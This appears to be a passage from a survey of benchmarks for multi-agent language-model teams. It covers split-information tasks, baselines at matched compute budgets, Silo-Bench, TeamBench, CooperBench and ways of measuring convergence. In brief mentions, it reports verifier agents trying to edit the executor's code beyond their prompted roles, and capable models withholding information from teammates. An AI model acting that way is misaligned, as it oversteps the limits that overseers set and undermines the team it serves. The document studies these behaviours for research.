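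The judge model seems reasonably reliable. A human annotator agreed with 69 of its 84 judgments, and two other judge models ranked the four agent models in the same order. But one of those judges lowered Claude Haiku's score from 0.294 to 0.241, a bigger change than the gap between the top two models. All four agent models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the 52% doesn't indicate what the best current models could do.

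Another game benchmark, Alem, scores coordination separately from the basic task. *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* reports that 13 language models earned an average of about 6% of the maximum reward. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5% on hard coordination, almost the same as reinforcement-learning agents trained for a billion steps.

### Cooperation in a split kitchen

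*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the Overcooked kitchen between two language-model agents. Each can reach only some of the ingredients and appliances, and only one knows the recipe, so they have to talk and pass items over a shared counter. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty. In early 2025, GPT-4o completed 94% of runs at the easiest level and 4% at the hardest.

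Their efficiency score compares an agent's actions with a reference plan:

(1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

m is the number of actions in the plan, n is the number the agent took, and D is the number that match the plan in the right order. The constant β sets the penalty for extra actions. With β = 1, an agent that takes six actions to complete a four-action plan scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.8. A request for help counts as correct if the requested action would raise the partner's score.

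*Beyond Task Success* (2026) examines whether successful teams in this game also coordinate efficiently. It looks for low redundancy, timely responses from the partner, useful signaling and results that hold up when the partner changes. The evidence comes from the record of each run, including repeated work, requests that a partner fulfilled late or never, and actions that the game's checker corrected.

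The study also tracks how much the agents' actions depend on each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* defines two actions by different agents as interdependent if the effect of the earlier one is a precondition of the later one. For example, one agent puts an onion on the counter and its partner picks it up. The pair of actions is constructive only if the onion contributes to the goal and doesn't return to the giver unchanged, so passing it back and forth doesn't count. A program can check these conditions without a language model as judge. But the definition covers only dependence through objects, so an agent gets no credit for stepping out of its partner's way.

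*Beyond Task Success* adds kitchens in which either agent could do everything alone. Cooperation there only saves effort, so the benchmark can show whether agents choose to cooperate when they don't have to. Across three families of models, teams often succeeded despite redundant actions and late or missing responses. Results depended strongly on which model played which role, so a fair test should try each model in both roles. Prompts that encouraged agents to reason about their partner's thinking improved some measures but did not reliably remove the problems.

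Other versions of the kitchen test different things:

- *Theory of Scene* (2026) opens the whole kitchen to both agents and removes messages. Nearly every run succeeds, so it counts the dishes delivered in 50 steps.
- *TandemBench* (2026) uses exact search to find moments when a coordination choice, such as where to hand over an item, changes the lowest possible cost.
- *DuoCook* (2026) has one model control both cooks, so it tests planning for two bodies but not coordination between separate agents.

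### Local sight in SwarmBench

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SwarmBench, which places language-model agents on a grid. Each agent sees a square of five by five cells around itself and remembers its last five rounds. It can broadcast an anonymous message of up to 120 characters, but only agents within that square receive it. Information from the far side of the grid has to pass from agent to agent, as in the ring of depot agents, but here the chain breaks when agents drift apart.

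| Task | What the agents do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Surround a faster prey | One point per capture |
| Synchronization | Switch all their lights on, then all off, and so on | One point per joint switch |
| Foraging | Carry food to a nest | One point per delivery |
| Flocking | Arrange themselves in a given shape | Largest reduction so far in their distance from the shape |
| Transport | Push a block out of the exit, then leave | For each agent that leaves, the share of time remaining |

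In the Transport task, the physics forces agents to cooperate, because a group can move the block only if its combined force at least equals the total mass of the agents and the block. Each agent has a mass of 1 and pushes with a force of 2, and the block has a mass of 5. Four agents supply a force of 8 against a total mass of 9, so it takes at least five, whose force of 10 equals the total mass. Of the 13 models, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored on this task.

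In other tasks, agents crowded together and blocked the way to the food or the nest. Foraging got worse as the team grew, but 16 agents did better than eight at Transport with a simpler block. A five-by-five view generally worked better than a three-by-three one, but a seven-by-seven view added little and made Transport results slightly worse.

Movement measures, such as how often agents pushed together, correlated more strongly with success than measures of message content did. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents coordinated mainly by watching each other. The evidence for this is rather weak, because a team can't score at Transport without pushing, so part of the correlation follows from the rules, and because some of the message measures are crude, such as the proportion of characters that are digits. Messages did help predict what an individual agent would do next.

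The agents also receive information beyond their local view, including their exact coordinates and the current score. In Synchronization, every agent can infer from a new point that all the lights match, including those it cannot see.

### Pitfalls and the controls that reveal them

A robot that drops a cup or can't find it may look like a bad teammate. To detect motor failures, researchers can repeat the test with oracle skills, which the simulator carries out directly. If the team then succeeds, coordination was not the main problem. In PARTNR, Chang and colleagues found that performance was lower with learned skills than with oracle skills.

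To measure how much of a team's loss comes from search and navigation, researchers can test a single agent under the same conditions. When MECoBench withheld object locations, the success rate for pairs of GPT-5-mini agents fell from 91.7% to 34.4%. A single agent's success rate fell by a similar amount, from 90.6% to 32.3%, so nearly all of the pairs' loss came from searching.

High-level actions can create the opposite problem by removing the difficulty that a benchmark is meant to test. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), which tests single agents, ready-made skills raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate by 52 points and those of two other models by 19 and 20. All three ended at 62–64%, which implies that the skills almost closed a gap of about 30 points between the models. Running some tasks with lower-level actions would show whether a ranking of teams depends on the high-level ones.

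Removing images is another useful control. When Chen and colleagues did this in CoCoBench, average success was 42.3%, compared with 40.6% with images. The menu of actions already names the relevant objects. In handover tasks, it also gives suppliers and receivers different actions, so the agents don't have to work out who does what. CoCoBench is therefore mainly a test of planning, and its results are weak evidence about teams that have to rely on cameras.

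Simulated runs take a lot of computing power, and researchers often do few of them. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* reports one run per configuration because computing power was limited, and SwarmBench uses five per model and task. Researchers can check how much results vary by repeating at least a sample of runs with different seeds and comparing the spread with the differences between teams. Shu and colleagues ran one model three times on 35 AgentWorld tasks. It succeeded on 54.3% each time, but the average number of rounds ranged from 15.3 to 18.9. Despite the identical success rates, the model may have succeeded on different tasks in different runs.

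All these results come from simulation, so they are weak evidence about real robots. The direct test is to run a sample of the same tasks on real robots and check whether the teams rank in the same order. A cheaper test is to add dropped objects, slow movements and lost messages to the simulator. If that changes the ranking, the original ranking is unlikely to hold on real robots.

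## Tasks that need coordination and the baselines that show it

A team's success is evidence of coordination only if the agents could not have succeeded without it. A researcher therefore needs a task that no agent can solve alone, as well as baselines, which are simpler setups whose scores on the same task can be compared with the team's.

### Designing a task for more than one agent

The simplest method is to split the information, as the depot task does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single agents, gives the condition that such a task must meet. Let Y be the right answer, S the information that every agent has, and X₁ to X_K the pieces that only one agent has. Messages can add information only if

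I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) > 0,

which means that the private pieces, taken together, reveal something about Y that S does not. If all agents get the same prompt, the left side is zero and no conversation can tell them anything new. They may still do better after a discussion, because models often improve when they spend more computation on a problem, but a single agent can spend extra computation too.

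The words "taken together" matter because an answer can depend on every agent's share. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Two agents who pool their digits can still only guess the answer and need the third to know it. The depot task is less strict, since agents 5, 6 and 7 would name C from their own shares without reading any messages. A stricter version would use only draws in which the fullest depot does not lead in any agent's share.

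Another method is to split permissions between roles, as *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does in 851 task templates, most of them software repairs. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files. An executor edits the files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then accepts or rejects the work. Each role runs in its own container, a sealed-off part of the computer, and the operating system blocks access to anything outside it. In 161 templates, the critical constraints appear only in the full requirements, so the executor depends on the planner to pass them on.

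A designer can also make the agents' steps depend on each other. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask two coding agents to add different features to the same program, each working on its own copy. The grader then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of the 652 tasks even the reference solutions conflict, so the agents have to agree on who changes what.

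The depot task's environment could split the permissions by accepting the team's answer only from agent 8. Alternatively, the task could make the steps interdependent by having the agents send trucks to the fullest depot, whose gate admits one truck per round.

To check that a task really needs a team, a researcher can test one agent that has only a team member's access. TeamBench calls this condition "Restricted" and uses it in a Teamwork Necessity Index:

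(team score − restricted score) / (solo score − restricted score)

If the solo agent scores 0.80, the restricted agent 0.30 and the team 0.60, the index is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, meaning the team has recovered 60% of the score a single agent loses without the full requirements. If the restricted agent does almost as well as the solo agent, the hidden requirements hardly matter, and Kim and colleagues leave such tasks out of their summary of the index.

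### Four baselines and what each rules out

| Baseline | In the depot task | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent has all 32 figures | The task is too hard for the model |
| No communication | Eight agents cannot send messages | The team does not need its messages |
| Fixed rule | A short program makes every decision | The task needs no judgment |
| Independent agents, same budget | Many solo agents answer separately, then vote | The gain comes from extra attempts |

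The solo baseline comes first because a team's failure says little about coordination if one fully informed agent fails too.

A no-communication baseline has to close every channel between agents, including indirect ones. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a simulated clinic in which silent teams using Claude Opus 5 did 11.5 percentage points better than teams whose agents could message each other. The result shows that direct messages did not help, but the silent agents may well have coordinated through shared patient notes, which they could still read and write.

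Switching off messages also gives each agent less to read, which may itself change the agent's behavior. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore tried a placebo, in which agents received messages whose content did not match the question. On a task with split evidence, a debating team beat a group of independent agents with a smaller budget, but did worse than both the placebo and random guessing among the four choices. Its win over the independent agents is therefore very weak evidence of coordination.

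A fixed rule shows how much a team can achieve without reasoning. In the depot task, agents that always name depot A agree in every run and are right in about a quarter of them, without sending a message. A consensus accuracy of 25% is therefore no better than this baseline. A better rule is for every agent to send its figures to all the others and add up the totals. This always finds the right depot, so a team of language models can at best match its accuracy. Fixed rules can also do surprisingly well on harder tasks. In a competition for teams with changing members, they matched the winners.

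The last baseline accounts for a team calling its model many more times than a single agent does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the problem with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A simple majority vote among five answers was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for five agents that debated and 67.0% for a single answer. The vote used the answers the agents gave before debating, so the debate used more model calls and lowered accuracy.

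Comparing a team only against a single answer from one agent seems to be a common mistake. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat that single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline could use several answers.

The number of independent attempts that use as many tokens as one team run is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

for K agents that talk for T rounds and read only the latest messages from the others. Here r is the reply's share of all tokens in one attempt. For eight agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this gives 16 + 28 = 44 attempts. Comparing such a team with one solo attempt, or even with eight, would favor the team.

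PACE tracks six resources: tokens, thinking tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. No comparison can equalize all six, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results. They can conclude that coordination helped if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources, and that it did not help if the team fails to beat a baseline that used no more. Any other result is inconclusive.

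*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team led a single agent by 1.5 percentage points when both used the same number of model calls, a difference well within the noise. When the team had two to three times as much computation, the two tied. The tie is more telling because the extra computation should have favored the team.

### What splitting the data costs

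Silo-Bench measures how much a team's success rate falls when its data is divided among its agents. Liu and colleagues wrote ten tasks for each of three levels of communication. The agents have no assigned roles and decide for themselves what to send and to whom. The table gives average success rates.

| Level | Example | Best pattern of messages | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
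| I | Find the largest number | Everyone reports to one agent | 62.0% | 27.4% | 20.7% |
| II | Compute running totals | Each agent passes a result to the next | 35.1% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| III | Sort all the data | Agents exchange data with all the others | 11.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| All | | | 36.9% | 16.9% | 8.2% |

The teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. There were 1,620 runs, one for each combination of 30 tasks, six team sizes, three channels and three models. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts and GPT-OSS with direct messages. All three models are open models from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

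DeepSeek's success fell from 61.2% in teams of two to 18.1% in teams of 100. Coordination is only part of the reason. Each agent's share of the data stays the same size, so a team of 100 has 50 times as much data to process as a team of two. Liu and colleagues correct for this by giving one agent the whole dataset for each team size. They then calculate the relative coordination cost:

1 − (team success rate / solo success rate)

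GPT-OSS solved 73.3% of level II tasks when one agent held all the data and 22.0% when the same data was split among ten agents, a relative drop of 70% (1 − 22.0/73.3 = 0.70). The drop was 15% for two agents at level I and 100% for 50 agents at level III, where no team succeeded.

The general pattern is more believable than the exact values. For two agents, the team success rates in this calculation average about 62% across the three levels, but the same model's rate in the main results is 34.4% at that size. The figures may come from different runs. The ratio is also unstable when the solo agent rarely succeeds. When given the data for 100 agents, the solo agent succeeded 10% of the time at level III, which is probably three correct answers out of 30.

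Another problem is that Silo-Bench's "success rate" measures the share of agents that gave the right answer, rather than consensus accuracy. Its results for single tasks include 99% and 52%, which six all-or-nothing runs could not produce. If nine of ten agents are right, the run apparently counts as 90%, even though the team did not agree. DeepSeek's 36.9% is therefore an upper limit on its consensus accuracy.

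The experiment has a solo baseline but no baseline for teams that can't communicate, which makes some high scores hard to interpret. DeepSeek scored 100% at finding the most common vote and 99.6% at checking whether a piece of text appears anywhere in the data. An agent might often guess either answer correctly from its own share of the data. Running the same teams without communication would show how often this happens.

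### Missing information or a failure to combine it?

Liu and colleagues argue that agents share enough information but fail to combine it, citing the gap between partial credit and full success. At level I, DeepSeek earned 88.0% partial credit but only 62.0% full success, a 26-point difference that they attribute to failures at the integration stage.

That gap does not isolate one cause, because level I gives partial credit to any answer close to the truth. If the depot agents had to report C's total of 112, an agent that never received agent 8's message would report 101. With a tolerance of 10%, it would earn partial credit despite missing an eighth of the data. An arithmetic error could produce the same answer.

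The logs are better evidence, and they point to both causes. Liu and colleagues sorted the failures in a set of about 300 runs, roughly half of which succeeded. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of their peers. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of its 100 peers. In 86 runs, an agent had all the data and still computed the wrong result. In 90, the agents submitted different answers. Some runs appear in more than one group. Failure to combine information was common, but lack of information was more common.

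A more direct test has a program handle part of the communication. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* used this method to distinguish agents that cannot use information from agents that do not share it. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though sharing it carried no penalty. Clear protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill, and small rewards for sharing information helped models that withheld it.

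In the depot task, the program could send all 32 figures to every agent as ordinary messages. If the agents still name the wrong depot, they have trouble combining the information. If they name the right one, the original team failed because the figures did not reach everyone.

### Roles that a prompt only requests

Many multi-agent teams assign roles only through prompts. One agent is told to plan and another to check, but nothing stops either from doing the whole job. TeamBench compared such teams with teams whose roles the operating system enforced. Pass rates did not differ significantly in 400 valid runs, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times under prompted roles and 72 times under enforced ones.

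Dividing the work didn't help much on average. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the full team beat the solo agent by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points. Verifiers also judged poorly in a separate experiment with mixed models, approving 49% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the 155 tasks by the single agent's score. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the lowest fifth of tasks, but 7 to 10 points lower on the top three fifths. They conclude that a team helps when a single agent struggles and hurts performance otherwise.

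This is plausible, but sorting by solo score probably exaggerates the effect. A solo agent's score on a task depends partly on luck, so the lowest fifth includes tasks on which the agent was unlucky. A second attempt at those tasks, whether by a team or by the same agent alone, would tend to score higher, and a second attempt at the top tasks would tend to score lower for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of solo runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with the team.

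### Two programmers and one agent per user

In CooperBench, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent that built both features. This result is fairly convincing because each agent can take up to 100 actions, which gave the pair a larger total allowance than the solo agent.

Communication did not significantly affect the pairs' success, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on it. It did reduce conflicts when the grader merged their code. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on which lines each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values that both features had to use.

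In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent adds another feature to build, some of this decline may come from the extra work rather than from coordination. Two agents that each succeed independently 83% of the time would both succeed in 69% of runs, and four such agents would all succeed in 47%. The observed 30.0% is lower than that, but a solo agent building three or four features would be a better comparison.

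MAMUBench, which Paliskara and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tests newer models in a different situation. Each agent works for its own user, and the users compete for something they share. The solo baseline is a coordinator, one agent that receives every user's request. The full study has 77 scenarios in four environments:

- API key: researchers' agents run jobs on a token budget that is too small for all of them.
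- Merge queue: four agents try to get their users' code fixes into a release before a deadline.
- Clinic: agents book urgent patients into a full calendar and find new times for the patients they displace.
- Personal assistant: agents arrange a group order or trip in which one user has a special request.

The table gives the percentage of the best possible result for the first two environments and the success rate for the clinic. The teams could send messages.

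| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the personal assistant environment, the coordinator fulfilled the special request about twice as often as the team. Agents needed to exchange messages both there and in the API key environment. Without messages, teams nearly always failed in the first and reached only 7% and 2% of the best result in the second.

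Another problem in larger teams was that many agents did nothing. In the API key environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

Paliskara and colleagues closed several of these gaps. In the API key environment, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's 84.3% appears to come from runs without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator. A fair test would give both the same instructions.

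On the personal assistant task, the researchers repeated failed runs both with various fixes and with no change. The unchanged Opus 5 teams succeeded in 45.5% of the repeats. Teams in which only a lead agent could place the order succeeded in 47.4%, so that fix made almost no difference, but without the unchanged repeats it would have seemed to repair nearly half the failures. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

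### Gains and losses at matched budgets

Some of the TeamBench researchers also ran a larger comparison, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*). It tested 260 combinations of benchmark, model and form of organization, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a central lead, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. The detailed results come from the preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns show how far the worst and best kinds of team were from the single agent, as a percentage of its score.

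| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

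Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another reads the news, and a lead agent combines their findings. But PlanCraft tasks are chains of short steps. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the item. A team with a lead agent assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up either took almost no effort.

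A team was unlikely to help once a single agent scored above about 45%. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Even that may slightly overstate its reliability, because there were only 16 cases of 20 tasks each, and a typical score was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The threshold also sorts cases by solo score, so luck may exaggerate its effect, as in TeamBench.

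The budgets were not fully matched. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every kind of organization, but teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. The single agent also had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the hybrid team, at nearly the same success rate, so the hybrid team must have used far more tokens in total, presumably on messages and tools. Under the PACE rule, the losses in PlanCraft are convincing because the teams did worse despite using more resources. The gains in finance are harder to judge, since a single agent with the same total budget might have closed part of the gap.

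The results for the independent agents are also inconclusive. They scored 37.0% on average, compared with 46.6% for the single agent, but the program that collected their answers joined them together without a vote or any check for errors. A proper vote might have done better.

### Searching the same code

Even a large difference in results can come from an unequal comparison. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. In one, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. In the other, agents worked independently, each on a section of code the researchers assigned. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

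However, the coordinating agents used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. That is 9.9 and 3.2 flaws per million tokens, which reduces the coordinating agents' lead from almost 13-fold to about 3-fold.

About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. In the core code alone, the coordinating agents found roughly five flaws per million tokens. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure. The estimate for the coordinating agents may be slightly low, since their 27 million tokens include work outside the core code.

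The experiment still found a possible benefit of coordination. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found flaws that the other missed. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic could test whether the forum caused any of this by giving 45 independent agents the same projects, budget and freedom to choose where to search.

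### Work that one agent cannot take on

One objection to solo baselines is that a single agent is not always an option. Patients may not want one agent to read everyone's medical details, and two companies negotiating a contract are unlikely to share one. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* lists private information and conflicting aims among the difficulties for an agent that serves several people. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, expect future systems to consist of agents built by different developers, with different information, privileges and tools. There might be nobody with the authority to replace those agents with a single one.

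Some tasks are also too large for a single agent. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 41 years to write as much as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team did. A dataset may be too large for one model to read at once.

But even when a dataset is too large for one agent to handle well, a team may not do better. In Silo-Bench, GPT-OSS alone solved 96.7% of level I tasks when given the data for two agents, but only 20.0% when given the data for 100. Teams fell from 82.0% to 10.0% over the same range and did worse than the solo agent at every size.

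When one agent can't legally or practically do the work, its score is still a useful estimate of what the team loses by keeping its information or permissions separate. But the team should be compared with baselines that respect the same limits, such as a fixed rule or a group of agents that don't communicate. For example, if the eight depot agents belonged to rival companies that refused to reveal their stock figures, the rule that adds up everyone's figures would be unavailable too. The agents could still vote on their first choices, and the team would have to do better than that vote.

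## Measuring convergence

Convergence time shows when a team reaches lasting agreement but not how it got there, so a benchmark should also measure how far apart the agents' answers are after each round. The logged answers are enough to calculate this.

### Disagreement after each round

If the answers are numbers, as in the test by Berdoz and colleagues, the simplest measure is the spread, the largest answer minus the smallest. Suppose the eight depot agents have to report the total stock in depot C. If six say 112, one says 100 and one says 124, the spread is 24. It is also 24 if four say 100 and four say 124, although that team is much more divided. The root-mean-square distance from the team's average distinguishes these cases, because it is 6 in the first and 12 in the second.

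Choices have no such distances, because depot A is no closer to B than to D. Here a researcher can calculate the share of agent pairs whose answers differ:

1 − Σv(v − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of agents, v is the number of votes for a choice, and the sum runs over all choices. Eight agents form 28 pairs. The invented votes below come from a new draw of stock figures.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Pairs that differ | Disagreement |
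|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 17 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 5 onward | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Round 0 holds the opening answers, which agents give before reading any messages. The environment sketched earlier counts these answers as round 1, so its convergence times would all be one round longer. Either convention works, but benchmark designers have to state which one they use.

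One dissenter produces a disagreement of 2/n, which is 0.25 in a team of eight but 0.02 in a team of 100. Under a fixed threshold such as 0.05, the small team would therefore have to be unanimous, but the large one would not. An agent that gives no answer should count as differing from everyone; otherwise, a team that gives no answers would appear unanimous.

Runs that start in agreement can be very common, and they need separate treatment because their convergence time is zero. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, which initially disagreed on only 1,048. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates its consensus rate only over questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

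### First agreement and lasting agreement

The team in the table first agrees in round 3, but one agent switches to B in round 4 and returns to C in round 5. The convergence time is the round in which lasting agreement begins, here round 5. To find it, a program searches backward through the log for the last round with any disagreement and adds one to that round's number.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) records a similar measure, the last round in which any agent changed its answer. This is useful but can't replace a measure of lasting agreement, because a team stuck at seven votes to one has also stopped changing its answers.

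How often agents' initial agreement breaks down probably depends on the task. For judgments of whether documents are relevant to a search, *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) took 651 cases in which agents agreed in round one and let them keep debating. The agreement still held in round two in 96% of these cases, and it remained about that stable through round five.

If a team first agrees in the final round, there is no later round to test whether the agreement lasts. If the log above ended at round 3, it would show a convergence time of three rounds. A benchmark can require agreement to hold for at least one more round and count runs that first reach agreement in the final round as unfinished.

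### The shortest possible time

If an answer depends on every agent's data, the team can't reliably reach it before that data has arrived. The minimum number of rounds is the network's diameter, the most steps a message needs to get between any two agents. The diameter is 1 if all eight depot agents can write to one another and 4 if they form a ring. In a ring of 100 agents it is 50, so the task would be impossible in ten rounds.

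Lasting agreement in round 5 is therefore quite fast for a ring, but it is five times the minimum number of rounds if every agent can write to every other. In a ring, the first agreement in round 3 would also look suspicious, because each agent would still lack the figures from the agent opposite and all eight would have named C on incomplete data.

The diameter is the true minimum only if one message can carry all the figures an agent has collected so far. A strict limit on message length raises the minimum.

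### Contraction rates and near-consensus

A contraction rate describes how quickly disagreement shrinks. If the rate is λ, each round leaves at most λ times the previous disagreement, so a rate of 0.5 at least halves it every round. Numbers that move closer by a constant factor may never become exactly equal. Researchers therefore often accept near-consensus, in which disagreement falls to a tolerance ε or below. From a starting disagreement D₀, this takes at most

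log(ε/D₀) / log λ

rounds, rounded up.

The best possible rate depends on which messages can get lost. *Tight Bounds for Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (2017) considers two agents when at most one of their two messages can be lost in each round. If each agent moves two thirds of the way toward any number it receives, a third of the gap remains whether one message arrives or both do, and no method can guarantee a rate better than 1/3. Moving halfway would close the gap in one round if both messages arrive but leave half of it if one is lost.

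*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) connects the contraction rate to a token budget. In its model, each agent's new position is a weighted average of its own position and those it receives. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas simulated five agents with a starting disagreement of 0.30 and a tolerance of 0.03, using assumed token costs. They measured disagreement as the root-mean-square distance from the average.

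| Who writes to whom | λ | Tokens per round | Most rounds needed | Actual rounds | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 0.25 | 600 | 2 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Ring | 0.72 | 100 | 8 | 6 | 600 |
| Everyone at first, then ring | 0.25, then 0.72 | 600, then 100 | 5 | 3 | 800 |

The last method switches to the ring once disagreement falls to 0.1. It needs at most one round at 600 tokens and four at 100, so 1,000 tokens guarantee near-consensus in this model. With only 650 tokens, the team failed because the first round left it 50 and the next required 100. Switching was a compromise, because it was slower than one alternative and used more tokens than the other, although Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas write that it dominates both.

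A later experiment replaced the simulated agents with language models that had to agree on a plan for a medical app. Each agent had a role, such as security reviewer or cost optimizer, and expressed its position as six numbers between 0 and 1. The tolerance was 0.05 and the limit was 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Everyone to everyone | Ring | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 12 rounds, 67,593 tokens | 17 rounds, 60,858 tokens | 9 rounds, 41,727 tokens |
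| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 rounds, 94,984 tokens | 18 rounds, 88,141 tokens | 14 rounds, 92,129 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Out of budget after 9 rounds | 13 rounds, 81,364 tokens | 11 rounds, 84,944 tokens |

The token counts are comparable only within a row, because Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas multiplied Gemini's counts by 0.75 and Claude's by 0.45. Switching was clearly best for GPT-5.4-Mini but not for the other two models.

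The language models did not behave much like the simulated agents. Their prompts contained the same weights, which should have brought the Claude team close to consensus in two rounds when every agent wrote to every other agent. But about 76% of the disagreement remained after each round, rather than the expected 25%. In the GPT team, disagreement rose twice. The prompts told agents to compromise in every round, and in tests without that instruction, disagreement often increased.

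Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas estimated the live contraction rate only after the run, so they could not have used it to guarantee the budget in advance. More fundamentally, *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some families of language models move outside the range of the opening positions, which a weighted average cannot do. For teams of these models, a contraction rate is a good summary of a finished run but not a reliable forecast.

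The tolerance also needs an exact definition. If 99 agents choose 0.50 and one chooses 0.80, their root-mean-square distance from the average is just under 0.03, so they pass the simulation's test despite the outlier. *New Contraction Bounds for Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which all the agents' values must fit inside a ball of radius ε, so the outlier would make the group fail.

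### Deciding when to stop

A benchmark can keep a team running to see whether its agreement lasts, but a deployed team has to decide when to stop. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2025) shows why a simple majority is a poor signal for stopping. In its example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

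In classical consensus procedures, a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted. Language-model agents may change their answers, so the Aegean protocol stops only when at least α agents give the same answer for β rounds in a row. For example, with α = 2 and β = 2, a majority for 17 in one round sets the count of consecutive rounds to one. If the majority switches to 13 in the next round, the count resets to one, and Aegean returns 13 if a majority gives that answer again in the following round.

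On grade-school math problems, three agents were right 85% of the time with β = 1 and about 98% with β = 2. With higher values of β, the agents took longer and were no more accurate.

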